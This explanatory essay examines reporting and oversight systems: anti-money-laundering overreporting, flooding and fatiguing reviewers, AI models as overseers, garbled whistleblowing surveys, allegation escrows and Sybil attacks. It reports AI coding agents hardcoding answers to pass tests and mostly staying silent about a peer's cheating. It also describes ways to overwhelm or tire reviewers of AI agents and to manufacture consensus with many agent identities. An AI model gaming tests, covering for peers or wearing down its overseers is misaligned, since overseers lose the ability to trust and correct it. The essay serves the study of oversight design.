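Suppose one in 500 normal-looking transfers is money laundering, investigators would uncover it one time in ten, and a report costs the bank $50 to file. If the bank doesn't report a normal-looking transfer, it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fine. With a fine of $100,000, not reporting costs the bank $20 on average, so it reports only the transfers that look suspicious. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting costs $200 on average, so the bank reports every transfer.

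Once the bank reports every transfer, the government learns nothing from a report, because a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than any other. In the model, the rate of successful prosecutions falls to what it would be with no reports, and society is worse off than with no reports because the bank has spent money on monitoring and filing. Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank then doesn't bother to monitor. Prosecutions therefore rise and then fall as fines increase. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea in economics that very high tax rates can bring in less revenue.

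One implication is that the best fine for not reporting goes down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then has reason to investigate more, which already makes silence riskier for the bank. Another is that cheaper reporting can make an existing fine too high, because the highest fine that avoids indiscriminate reporting is proportional to the cost of filing. If software halves that cost, a fine that used to be safe may be up to double the new limit. This matters for AI agents, which can write a plausible report for almost nothing.

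Takáts suggests lowering fines, giving banks that report well a period of immunity, or charging a fee for each report. Each extra report takes reviewers' time away from the others, and a fee makes the reporter bear some of that burden. The government could return the money to the industry so that banks as a group lose nothing. A fee makes more sense for a bank with a legal duty to report than for an ordinary user, who can decide not to report.

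The model depends on the report being only a yes or no. If the bank could also credibly convey how suspicious it was, the government could work through the strongest cases first and ignore the rest. The model also depends on banks being blamed only for the cases they miss. AI companies may be moving towards that position. The public criticism of OpenAI in the Canadian case was about a user it did not report to the police, and a company that is blamed only for failing to report has the same reason as a bank to refer doubtful cases. OpenAI's figures are too sparse to show whether it has begun to do so.

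### Do banks really cry wolf?

American data from the period fit the model. Takáts reports that fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks filed about 20,000 more suspicious activity reports each year than the year before between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more between 2001 and 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, though estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, worried that banks were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

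FinCEN's complaint is more convincing evidence than the trends, because it describes the behaviour that the model predicts. The trends cover only a few years and could have other explanations. For example, prosecutors may have charged more launderers with the underlying crime instead.

Evidence from Italy is more careful and more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013. It compared the change in reports at each of the 325 banks that had an on-site inspection with the change at similar banks that had none. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which rates every report it receives, saw similar increases in high-risk and low-risk reports, and the share of high-risk reports did not change significantly.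 This suggests that banks were not merely protecting themselves, since the extra reports would then have been mostly worthless.

The banks' own risk ratings were more favorable, with high-risk reports rising by 17% and low-risk ones by only 7%. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely tried to find riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they had. If the banks were exaggerating, the government could not fix Takáts's problem simply by asking reporters how suspicious they find each transaction.

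The study has some limits. Regulators did not choose banks for inspection at random, and matching can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. The researchers also worked for the two authorities whose inspections they evaluated.

The Italian result is also consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure on banks will at first produce more useful reports. The pressure on Italian banks may still have been low enough for this to happen. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to some action, but that action could be as mild as a letter of reprimand, which is far less severe than a $50 million fine. Inspectors can also examine how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missed cases only encourages it to file more.

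Even so, more reports can still overload investigators when quality stays constant. If reports rise by 18% and the useful share stays the same, investigators need 18% more time to read them all. Without that time, they will find no more launderers than before, because they will read the same number of reports and the same share will be useful.

The Netherlands got fewer and better reports from its banks. Both the Netherlands and the United States had replaced fixed reporting rules with a system that asked banks to judge the risk themselves, partly to stop them from reporting too much. Gara and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that reports became more informative only in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, while American supervisors favoured harsh sanctions. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sanctions, because the two countries differ in many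 other ways, but it does show that a legal duty to report doesn't inevitably flood the authorities with reports. The Dutch approach may be difficult to copy in a country whose legal system relies on deterrence.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker who wants to overload reviewers can take advantage of whatever capacity the honest flags have left. Suppose the market's reviewers can check 40 cases a day and the monitor sends them a similar batch of 38 flags every day. They can just keep up. One morning an attacker files 400 junk reports, and the reviewers, who can't tell them apart from the rest without opening them, pick 40 of the 438 cases at random. On average they will reach

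40 × 18 / 438 ≈ 1.6

of the 18 violators that the monitor caught. On about one such day in six they would reach none. A violator who was certain to face a review before the flood now has a 9% chance of facing one that day.

The reviewers finish the day of the attack with 398 unread cases. They normally have time for only two more cases a day than they receive, so they need another 199 days to clear the backlog, even if the attacker never returns. A team that runs close to its capacity recovers slowly from a surge like this, though it looks efficient on normal days.

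A better monitor would help little, because it would make fewer mistakes of its own but wouldn't reduce junk reports from other sources. If OpenAI's improvement carried over to the market, the monitor would send 20 flags a day instead of 38, but the reviewers would still face 420 cases on the day of the flood and would reach about 1.7 violators.

Reviewing all 438 cases on the same day would take 11 times as many reviewers. A cheaper option is to start with the cases that have the strongest evidence instead of picking at random. Bare accusations then go to the back of the queue, and the attacker has to work to make each junk report look plausible. Ignoring reporters with a poor record would also reduce the number of checks. Both methods reduce the harm from flooding, but they can also delay a true report from a newcomer with little evidence.

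AI agents could make it easier and faster to flood reviewers with flags. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of multi-agent systems.

### Reviewers who get tired

The flood example assumes that reviewers check 40 cases properly and then stop. People under pressure may carry on and check the remaining cases badly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI coding agents, which often have to pause and ask a person to approve a risky action such as deleting files. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score and escalates it to the reviewer if the score is high enough. The reviewer's reliability r, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they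 have already reviewed:

r = max(r_min, 1 − slope × excess load).

The excess load is the number of reviews beyond the reviewer's capacity. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, r_min, at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and the chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% at the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

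If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets some dangerous ones through itself, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer is tired by the time a dangerous one arrives and may miss it. Turan ran the model on 125 actions at different escalation rates and found that the safest rate was always below 100%.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
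|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A company can't use these percentages to decide how much to escalate. Turan labelled the 125 actions himself and chose hard cases, so two-thirds of them count as dangerous. A real coding agent mostly does routine things, so escalating 64% of its actions would probably be far too much. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model judge the actions as three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately on which were risky.

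More importantly, no human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and says that the peak below full escalation follows from that assumption. People may well get careless after hundreds of approvals, but this study doesn't show whether that happens after 25 or 250, or how much a break would restore their attention. In the model, reviewers take no breaks, and a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

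The result also depends on the order in which actions are reviewed. In the model, escalating a harmless action does damage only because it uses up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest actions, adding less risky ones at the end would never make things worse, because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and the guard would have let them all through. A day's reports can be sorted by risk, but requests from a coding agent waiting for permission usually can't, so the case for limiting escalation is stronger for live approvals than for reports that can wait a few hours.

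Tired reviewers may also make different mistakes in different jobs. Turan's reviewer errs only by approving something dangerous, because "approve" is the easy answer when an agent is waiting. A tired moderator with a long list of complaints might find it easier to uphold them all, which would hurt innocent targets.

Someone can tire reviewers on purpose. In Turan's simulation, enough harmless filler tired the reviewer into approving a harmful action. Escalating fewer routine actions meant that more filler was needed, but it did not remove the weakness.

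### AI reviewers and false alarms

Language models are a natural choice for checking other AI systems' work before it reaches a person because they don't get tired, but their mistakes can also create overload. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five language models as overseers on 19 small tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant meant to meet several requirements, such as good food at a low price. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer had to accept or reject it. When the recommendation broke a requirement, the displayed customer reviews always included one that exposed the violation.

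The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the trace, the assistant's written account of how it reached its answer. Each overseer judged every recommendation with no trace, with a short summary, and with a detailed walk-through in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement. The detailed trace made the overseers more suspicious. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they were about, moving from no trace to a detailed one cut the share of bad recommendations the overseers missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of good ones they rejected from 39% to 60%.

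These are averages over five very different models. The most elaborate trace added a specific claim to have double-checked one requirement. With that trace, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 96% of good recommendations, up from 58% with no trace. The rate rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a company could not have caught those mistakes by having a person review only the uncertain cases.

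Poor presentation of the evidence caused much of the problem. About 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review eliminated that complaint and cut Qwen's rejection rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, the three less robust models rejected more good work as the trace grew more detailed. They often treated the lack of a review confirming a requirement as evidence of a fault, so a longer list of claims gave them more grounds for rejection.

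The near-perfect detection rate is less impressive because the decisive evidence was always visible. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a detailed trace could hide an error that takes work to find. Nineteen restaurant tasks are also a narrow basis for predictions about fraud or violence. The two steadier models came from the same developer.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed trace is worth having only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. That figure assumes that half of the recommendations are bad. With the same error rates but the market's base rate of 2%, a missed violation would have to do more than 700 times as much harm as a false alarm, because innocent agents far outnumber violators. If an overseer with these error rates examined all 1,000 agents, it would wrongly flag about 380 of them if it saw no traces and about 590 if it saw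 detailed ones. Reviewers who can check 40 cases a day would then be about as overloaded as they were by the attacker's 400 junk reports, even without an attack.

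## True reports that are never made

Reviewers can check every report they receive and still miss most violations, because many witnesses never report what they saw. Witnesses withhold true reports mainly because they fear retaliation, are colluding with the target, or are indifferent. A colluding witness may have taken a bribe or a share of the proceeds. An indifferent one may think the conduct is normal or see no reason to spend time on a form.

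An organisation has to know which of these causes applies before it can choose a remedy. Hiding the reporter's identity helps a frightened witness but gives an indifferent one no reason to speak. A reward might persuade the indifferent witness, but to persuade an accomplice it would have to exceed what the target is paying them.

Witnesses can be afraid even if nobody has threatened them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, cite research on a World Bank programme in Kenya's arid lands. Local communities did not report serious corruption that was hurting them, because they feared losing later projects. If a donor responds to a scandal by withdrawing its money, the people who exposed it are worse off.

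### What silence shows

The number of complaints depends on how much misconduct there is and how many witnesses are willing to report it. If 2% of a company's staff complain about bullying, the share who were bullied could be 2%, if every victim reported it, or 40%, if one in twenty did. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove more generally that, under a single enforcement policy, any share of people complaining is consistent with any level of misconduct from zero to 100%, given some combination of fears and motives.

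Silence can be a bad sign, because a target who does more harm has more reason to frighten witnesses. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023) that workers may be least willing to report harassment where it is worst. An early study of the auction site eBay found that 99.1% of feedback was positive, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel attribute to fear of retaliation. Most of those trades may also have gone well, but the feedback alone can't show how much of it was due to fear.

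### How an investigation exposes the person who complained

Chassang and Padró i Miquel model the problem with an authority, a target who may be corrupt, and a witness who knows whether the target is corrupt. The authority first announces how often it will intervene (for example, with an audit or inspection) after a complaint and how often after silence. The target then decides whether to be corrupt, and can threaten to punish the witness if the authority intervenes. Finally, the witness decides whether to complain. The target never sees the complaint, only whether the authority intervenes.

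If the authority intervenes only after complaints, every intervention proves that the witness complained. The target can therefore deter complaints by threatening terrible retaliation. If this works, the witness says nothing, the authority stays away, and the target never has to carry out the threat. The authority's records then show no complaints and no corruption.

The authority can weaken the threat by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. This is a form of garbling, which means adding deliberate randomness so that an intervention or record does not reveal who complained. Suppose the target thinks there is a 10% chance that the witness has complained. If the authority intervenes after 20% of complaints and 5% of silences, the chance that an intervention followed a complaint is

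(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.020 / 0.065 ≈ 31%.

The table shows what would happen under different policies with 1,000 such targets, 100 of whom face a complaint.

| Intervention rate after a complaint | Intervention rate after silence | Interventions after complaints | Interventions after silence | Chance that an intervention followed a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
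| 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

At 31%, a witness can plausibly deny having complained. A target who threatens to retaliate after every intervention now also has to retaliate after the random ones, against witnesses who kept quiet.

The size of the threat that the target needs depends on the ratio of the two intervention rates. Let s₁ be the chance of an intervention after a complaint, s₀ the chance after silence, and λ = s₁/s₀. Let v₁ be what an intervention is worth to a witness who complained, v₀ what it is worth to one who kept quiet, and r the harm the witness suffers from retaliation. A witness to corruption complains if

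s₁(v₁ − r) ≥ s₀(v₀ − r), which is the same as r ≤ (λv₁ − v₀) / (λ − 1).

In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrations, v₁ is 4 and v₀ is 1. If the authority is 20 times as likely to intervene after a complaint as after silence, the target can silence the witness with retaliation of just over 4.2. If the authority is only twice as likely to intervene, the target needs more than 7.

To find the best policy in the same illustration, suppose the target gains 5 from corruption, loses 10 from an intervention if it is corrupt, and loses 20 for each unit of retaliation. Silencing the witness then benefits a corrupt target only if λ is above about 9.7. Intervening after 50% of complaints is just enough to cancel the gain from corruption. The authority should therefore investigate half of all complaints and about 5% of silences. In the model, this policy stops both corruption and retaliation,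 but one honest target in twenty still faces an investigation.

If the authority investigated every complaint, it would have to investigate about 10% of cases without a complaint to keep the same ratio. Ignoring some complaints therefore spares honest targets from investigation. It also looks like a cover-up, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that a government may prefer to investigate every complaint for that reason.

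### Scaling up enforcement

Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive a practical rule from the model. The authority should first find a ratio between the two intervention rates low enough that people are willing to complain, then raise both rates in proportion until complaints fall far enough. In the table, doubling both rates leaves the chance that an intervention followed a complaint at 31%. Quadrupling only the response to complaints raises that chance to 64%, and some witnesses may stop reporting.

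Raising both rates in proportion also lets the authority learn from complaints it can't verify. In the model, if the ratio stays the same, the pattern of complaints about a target changes only if the target's conduct changes, and tougher enforcement never makes a target more corrupt. So if complaints drop from 30% of cases to 12% after both rates double, at least 18% of targets must have stopped being corrupt, even if some reporters are malicious.

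The inference fails if the ratio changes at the same time. In one of the paper's examples, the authority intervenes more often and also gives reporters more protection. Corruption rises from zero to 30%, but the change looks successful because complaints fall from 70% of cases to 30%. The earlier complaints were all malicious. The extra interventions hurt honest targets too, which made honesty less attractive.

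The paper's only real-world evidence is an anecdote from Britain. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which examined the accounts of listed companies, investigated only when it received a complaint. It then began investigating a significant number of companies each year even without a complaint. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year between 1999 and 2004 to 50 a year between 2005 and 2011. The most likely witness to false accounts is the company's own auditor, who risks losing a client by reporting. Under the new policy, an auditor could report and let the client think the investigation was routine. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case merely suggestive, since other changes could explain the rise.

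The main model lets the target use threats but not bribes. In an appendix, Chassang and Padró i Miquel give conditions under which a target would not pay for silence. Unlike a successful threat, a bribe costs the target money each time it works. Those conditions will not hold everywhere, so the model is more informative about fear than about collusion. Garbling also protects liars by giving malicious reporters the same deniability as honest ones. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a revised version of the paper, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, in 2019.

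### An experiment in Bangladesh

Garbling can start when a worker's answer goes into the record, before the authority decides anything. Boudreau and colleagues tried this with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

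The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer recorded the worker's answer. In the garbled version, the system recorded every "yes" but changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand, so workers knew they would not be the only ones with a "yes" on record.

| | Workers reporting it in the ordinary version | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
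|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The increases exclude the random "yes" answers. Because the researchers knew how many answers the system had changed, they could work out how many workers had really said yes:

share who said yes = (share recorded as yes − 0.2) / 0.8.

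For example, if 26.2% of records are marked yes, about 7.7% of the workers actually answered yes. The relative increases look large partly because so few workers reported harassment in the ordinary version, but an extra 4 or 5 workers in every 100 is still a large effect.

The experiment also shows that the company would have learned little from its existing channels. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment in the ordinary version whether they had already reported it inside the factory. From the answers, they estimate that the company would have known about physical harassment of 1.0% of workers and sexual harassment of 1.9%. Across all the garbled versions, the figures were 5.7% and 7.7%.

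The garbled version is harder to explain and may have confused some workers. Two comprehension questions tested for this, and 8.8% of workers got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted those workers as having said no, garbling still raised each kind of report by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Garbling also didn't seem to make workers more trusting in general. A later question asked whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and the interviewer recorded everyone's answer as given. Workers who had just answered the garbled questions were no more likely than the others to say yes.

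Two other attempts to build trust had no clear effect on reports overall. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some surveys left out the worker's team and supervisor.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers. They also had no independent record of who had suffered harassment, so they can't show that every additional report was true. But workers had little to gain from lying, since management was to receive only totals.

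An older technique lets people add the noise themselves. A respondent might roll a die in private, say "yes" on a 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. Boudreau and colleagues point out that people often ignore the die when the roll requires the embarrassing answer. If people say "yes" only when it is true, a "yes" is as incriminating as it would be without the die. The Bangladeshi system prevents this by changing the answers itself, but workers then have to trust that it works as the interviewer says.

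### One record proves little

Garbling makes each individual record weak evidence. With 5.7% of workers reporting physical harassment, the chance that a recorded "yes" came from a worker who said yes is

0.057 / (0.057 + 0.943 × 0.2) ≈ 23%.

For sexual harassment, it is about 29%. A company that disciplined a supervisor over one such record would usually be acting on a random number. It can use the records to compare plants, decide on training, or choose where to investigate, but it needs other evidence before it punishes anyone.

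Randomness also makes the totals less precise. If the system changed each "no" independently in a survey of 1,000 workers, the estimate of physical harassment would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the true figure is 5.7%. The researchers reduced this error by having the system select exactly two of every ten consecutive workers and record a "yes" for both, whatever they said. With 1,000 workers, this would cut the typical error to about 0.4 points. But it gives workers less protection if the records leak, because three "yes" records in a group of ten would show that at least one worker had complained.

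### Waiting for a second accuser

Another way to address fear is an allegation escrow, which stores a report unread and releases it only when someone else names the same target. This allows a victim who would never go first to file a report. The reports are also more convincing than public accusations, because each victim wrote theirs before knowing about the other. Boudreau and colleagues trace allegation escrows to a 2012 proposal by Ayres and Unkovic.

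An escrow does not help a target's only victim. In the Bangladeshi factories, teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of a second such report. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic about escrows. The survey reached an average of seven workers per team, but teams averaged about 53 eligible workers (5,948 across 112 teams). If 7.7% of a 53-person team suffered sexual harassment, there would be about four victims, and a random sample of seven workers would rarely include two of them. An escrow open to the whole team could therefore find more matches than the survey did. But teams typically had two supervisors, so the victims might not all name the same one, and some would never use the escrow.

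False accusers can exploit an escrow because a match counts as corroboration. Two people who agree on a story can release their own reports, and one person with a second identity may be able to do this alone. Someone with a grudge can also leave a false report in the escrow and wait for an unrelated complaint to make it look credible. Even a match between independent reporters can be weak evidence. In the example market, two independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 5 raise the probability of guilt to only about 34%.

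The escrow can also leak information to the target. If it notifies depositors of a match immediately, a target can find out whether anyone has accused them by filing a report against themselves under another name. The escrow's operator could prevent this by verifying identities and having an investigator examine each match before anyone is notified. But the operator would then hold a list of frightened witnesses that a target would want to obtain.

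### When adding up accusations weakens each one

Someone who faces several accusations may look guilty even if none of them is convincing on its own. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a defendant committed one offence and, independently, an 80% chance that they committed another. If the judge requires 90% certainty, neither charge succeeds. But the chance that the defendant committed at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) gives this example and notes that companies routinely use the combined probability when they fire someone over many complaints.

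The calculation takes the strength of each accusation as given. In the latest version of their work, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (2024), Pei and Strulovici argue that this strength depends on the rule for reaching a verdict, because the rule changes what offenders and witnesses do. In their model, a potential offender has two opportunities to offend, each with its own witness. Witnesses suffer for accusing, and suffer more if the defendant goes free. Some witnesses also have a grudge and might accuse an innocent person.

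When the punishment is severe, a judge who relies on the combined probability will in effect convict only if both witnesses accuse. Suppose a witness who saw an offence accuses half the time, and one who saw nothing accuses 10% of the time. An innocent defendant then has a 1% chance of conviction (0.1 × 0.1). The chance rises to 5% after one offence (0.5 × 0.1) and 25% after two (0.5 × 0.5). The second offence adds 20 percentage points to the risk, compared with 4 for the first, so an offender may commit one offence but not both.

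In general, let q₁₁ be the chance of conviction when both witnesses accuse, q₁₀ and q₀₁ the chances when only one does, and q₀₀ the chance when neither does. Committing one offence makes the other less attractive whenever

q₁₁ + q₀₀ − q₁₀ − q₀₁ > 0.

A victim can also work out that the other witness probably saw nothing, so an accusation is likely to stand alone and end in an acquittal. Some victims therefore keep quiet. Someone with a grudge who saw nothing reasons that the other witness may well have a genuine complaint, which gives a false accusation a better chance of success. The rates at which victims and non-victims make accusations therefore move closer together, and accusations become almost uninformative as the punishment becomes very large compared with the gain from offending.

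Offending is then common despite the severe punishment. If accusations carry no information, convicted people are no more likely to be guilty than anyone else in the model. A judge who accepts at most 20% wrongful convictions can therefore convict only if about 80% of potential offenders have offended.

One remedy is to judge each accusation separately. In the model, this makes the chance of conviction proportional to the number of accusations, so q₁₁ is twice q₁₀ and the expression above equals zero. Committing one offence no longer changes how much the other adds to the chance of conviction, victims have no reason to expect to be the only accuser, and accusations become more informative. But some offenders will now commit both offences.

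Separate judgement is not always better. The 2021 version describes witnesses' honesty with an index R, which is higher when fewer people are inclined to accuse falsely. If π is the largest acceptable share of wrongful convictions, separate judgement leads to fewer offences only when

R > (1 − π) / (2π) + 1.

With π at 20%, judging accusations separately works better only if R is above 3. If R is 5, it leads to an average of about 0.65 offences per potential offender, compared with 0.8 if both witnesses have to accuse. If false accusers are more common and R is below 3, requiring both accusations works better.

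The other remedy is a milder punishment. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019), an early version of the work, Pei and Strulovici explain that the problem arises when the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime. A platform whose only penalty is a permanent ban might therefore get more useful reports if it also used temporary suspensions.

In the model, everyone understands the rules and offenders calculate their risks carefully, which real harassers may not do. The argument also concerns separate offences with separate witnesses, so it is no reason to ignore agreement among several people who independently report the same post. It does suggest that a platform should be careful about banning someone because many doubtful complaints about different incidents add up to a high score.

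### AI agents that keep quiet about their peers

AI agents also leave violations unreported, even when no one can retaliate. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put agents in teams of three and gave each agent a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth teammate then announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer directly into its code. The study checked whether each agent's final report told the user about the teammate's cheating.

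About 30% of the 420 agents in these teams reported the teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the agents expected an auditor to read the chat. The other five models did so in 0% to 20% of cases. The published percentages imply that the two Claude models made 108 of the 126 reports about the teammate.

Some agents stayed silent because they hadn't read the teammate's message. Only 332 of the 420 agents opened it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did, because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. The other four non-Claude models reported the teammate in about 18 of 240 cases, though most of their agents had read the message.

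The models that stayed quiet usually cheated on their own tasks, while the Claude models never did. Some of the cheating agents called cheating a team norm. When the teammate had confessed to cheating, 13.7% of them called it normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. An agent that thinks a shortcut is normal may see nothing to report, and one that has taken the same shortcut would draw attention to itself by reporting it. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Fear of the teammate is an unlikely explanation, since it posted one message and had no way to punish anyone, and there was no bribe.

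Telling agents that a human auditor would read the chat made no statistically significant difference to how many reported the teammate (31.0%, compared with 29.0% of the others). It roughly doubled the share of agents that discussed their own tasks in the chat, from 3.2% to 6.3%, although they had been instructed not to. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents seem to have treated the auditor as someone to tell about a problem.

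Nobody had asked the agents to report their teammates, which may matter more than anything about the auditor. In Guey and colleagues' experiment with hidden messages, a one-sentence request was enough to prompt reports, but some were of harmless messages. Asking for reports can therefore overcome indifference but also give reviewers extra work.

### Agents that can stop each other

Another approach is to give agents the power to prevent harm themselves, so that less depends on their reports. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines a property called peer k-oversight. A group's decision process has this property if, on every path to a harmful outcome, at least k agents could each have prevented the harm at some point, whatever the others did from then on.

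In one example, six factories take turns dumping a pollutant into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes and chooses one, and the fish in a lake die if four factories use it. If a single AI agent decides for all six factories, only that agent can prevent the harm, so the process has 1-oversight. If three agents control two factories each and take their turns in the right order, then whenever fish die, at least two agents could each have saved them. The process then has 2-oversight, which protects against one rogue agent. Protection against k colluding agents requires (k + 1)-oversight.

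Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. But the definition covers only what agents are able to do. An agent that sees a peer heading for disaster may do nothing, as most of the non-Claude agents did when their teammate confessed. A developer would need to test whether agents use the power they have, especially if all of them run on the same model.

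### What an AI agent has to lose

The theory of retaliation applies to any agent that expects to lose something by reporting and acts differently as a result, whether or not it feels fear. A trading agent that pursues profit could lose a great deal if its largest trading partner stopped dealing with it. A coding agent whose work ends with its final report has much less to lose. If the retaliation comes a week later, it may fall on a different copy of the model, which matters to the copy deciding whether to report only if that copy has been trained or instructed to care.

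An agent's owner can also have something to lose from a report. A company that fears losing an important customer may tell its agent not to report that customer.

For a threat to work, the target must also be able to find out about the complaint. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's main model, the target sees only whether an intervention took place. Agents that share a memory or a log might be able to read the complaint itself, and random interventions would then not protect the reporter, so the reporting channel must first be private. But agents usually have to put threats in writing, so an overseer that can read their messages is more likely to detect intimidation than an employer is to overhear a spoken threat.

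Random audits are probably easier to carry out on software than on companies. An overseer can replay an agent's transactions without closing a shop or alarming its customers, so frequent audits when no one has reported anything do less harm to honest targets. But such audits encourage reports only from agents that are keeping quiet to avoid retaliation. An indifferent agent would still have no reason to report, though the audits might catch violations it ignores.

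Researchers could change the coding experiment to find out which problem they have. They could let the cheating teammate refuse to help with a later task, and tell the agents that it can. If the Claude models then reported the teammate less often, retaliation would affect reporting by software too, and the researchers could add random audits to see whether reporting recovered.

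## Fake identities and copied AI monitors

One person who controls several identities can defeat an allegation escrow by posing as both accusers, or defeat a rule that hides a post after 15 reports by filing all 15. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone gains influence by controlling many identities that look like separate participants. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI agent with many identities could manufacture a consensus, manipulate a reputation system or saturate "any process that uses the number of agents as a signal".

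Twenty reports can also be no stronger evidence than one when real people report whoever their group has chosen to target, as in E47, or when honest strangers all see the same planted evidence. Checking identities doesn't help in these cases because it only works against fake accounts.

| Who files the twenty reports | Are they different people? | Did each form their own view? | Would a perfect identity check expose the problem? |
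|---|---|---|---|
| One person with twenty accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Twenty members of a group that chose the target | Yes | No | No |
| Twenty strangers fooled by one forged document | Yes | Yes, but from the same evidence | No |

AI agents can make it hard to tell fake accounts from a crowd of separate participants. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate. Those agents argued so confidently that the others moved towards the attacker's answer. Reid and colleagues class this as a Sybil attack, but the agents that were persuaded were separate participants, and an identity check would have passed all of them.

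### Why a network can't guarantee that two identities are two people

In 2002, Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a large computer network cannot rule out fake identities unless it has a trusted authority to certify them. He assumed conditions as favourable to the defenders as he could, in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and nobody can forge a digital signature. Signatures stop an attacker from using someone else's identity but not from creating a second one.

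A participant can check whether two identities belong to different parties by asking an authority, testing the identities directly, or relying on others who have tested them. Douceur shows that without an authority, the other two methods are insufficient.

A direct test of whether two identities belong to different parties has to demand something that two parties can do and one can't, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But each puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve in that time. An attacker with ρ times that participant's computing power can therefore pass as ρ identities, so if the weakest participant has an old laptop, an attacker with a hundred times its power can pass as a hundred participants.

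The tests must also run at the same time. If they run one after another, the attacker can solve a puzzle for the first identity, then use the same computer for the second, and so on without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a tester can give each identity a large file to keep and ask for random pieces of it for months. However, this would also take up most of the honest participants' storage.

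Fake identities are even easier to create when members rely on each other to vouch for newcomers. Suppose the network admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for. Once attackers hold q identities, they can use them to vouch for as many new ones as they like. Even an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest member can get several identities if honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker passes the tests of q members under one name, then those of another q members under a second name, and so on. With 1,000 honest members and q set to ten, the attacker can get 100 identities this way.

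To prevent all this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test everyone at once, and each new identity would need more participants vouching for it than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

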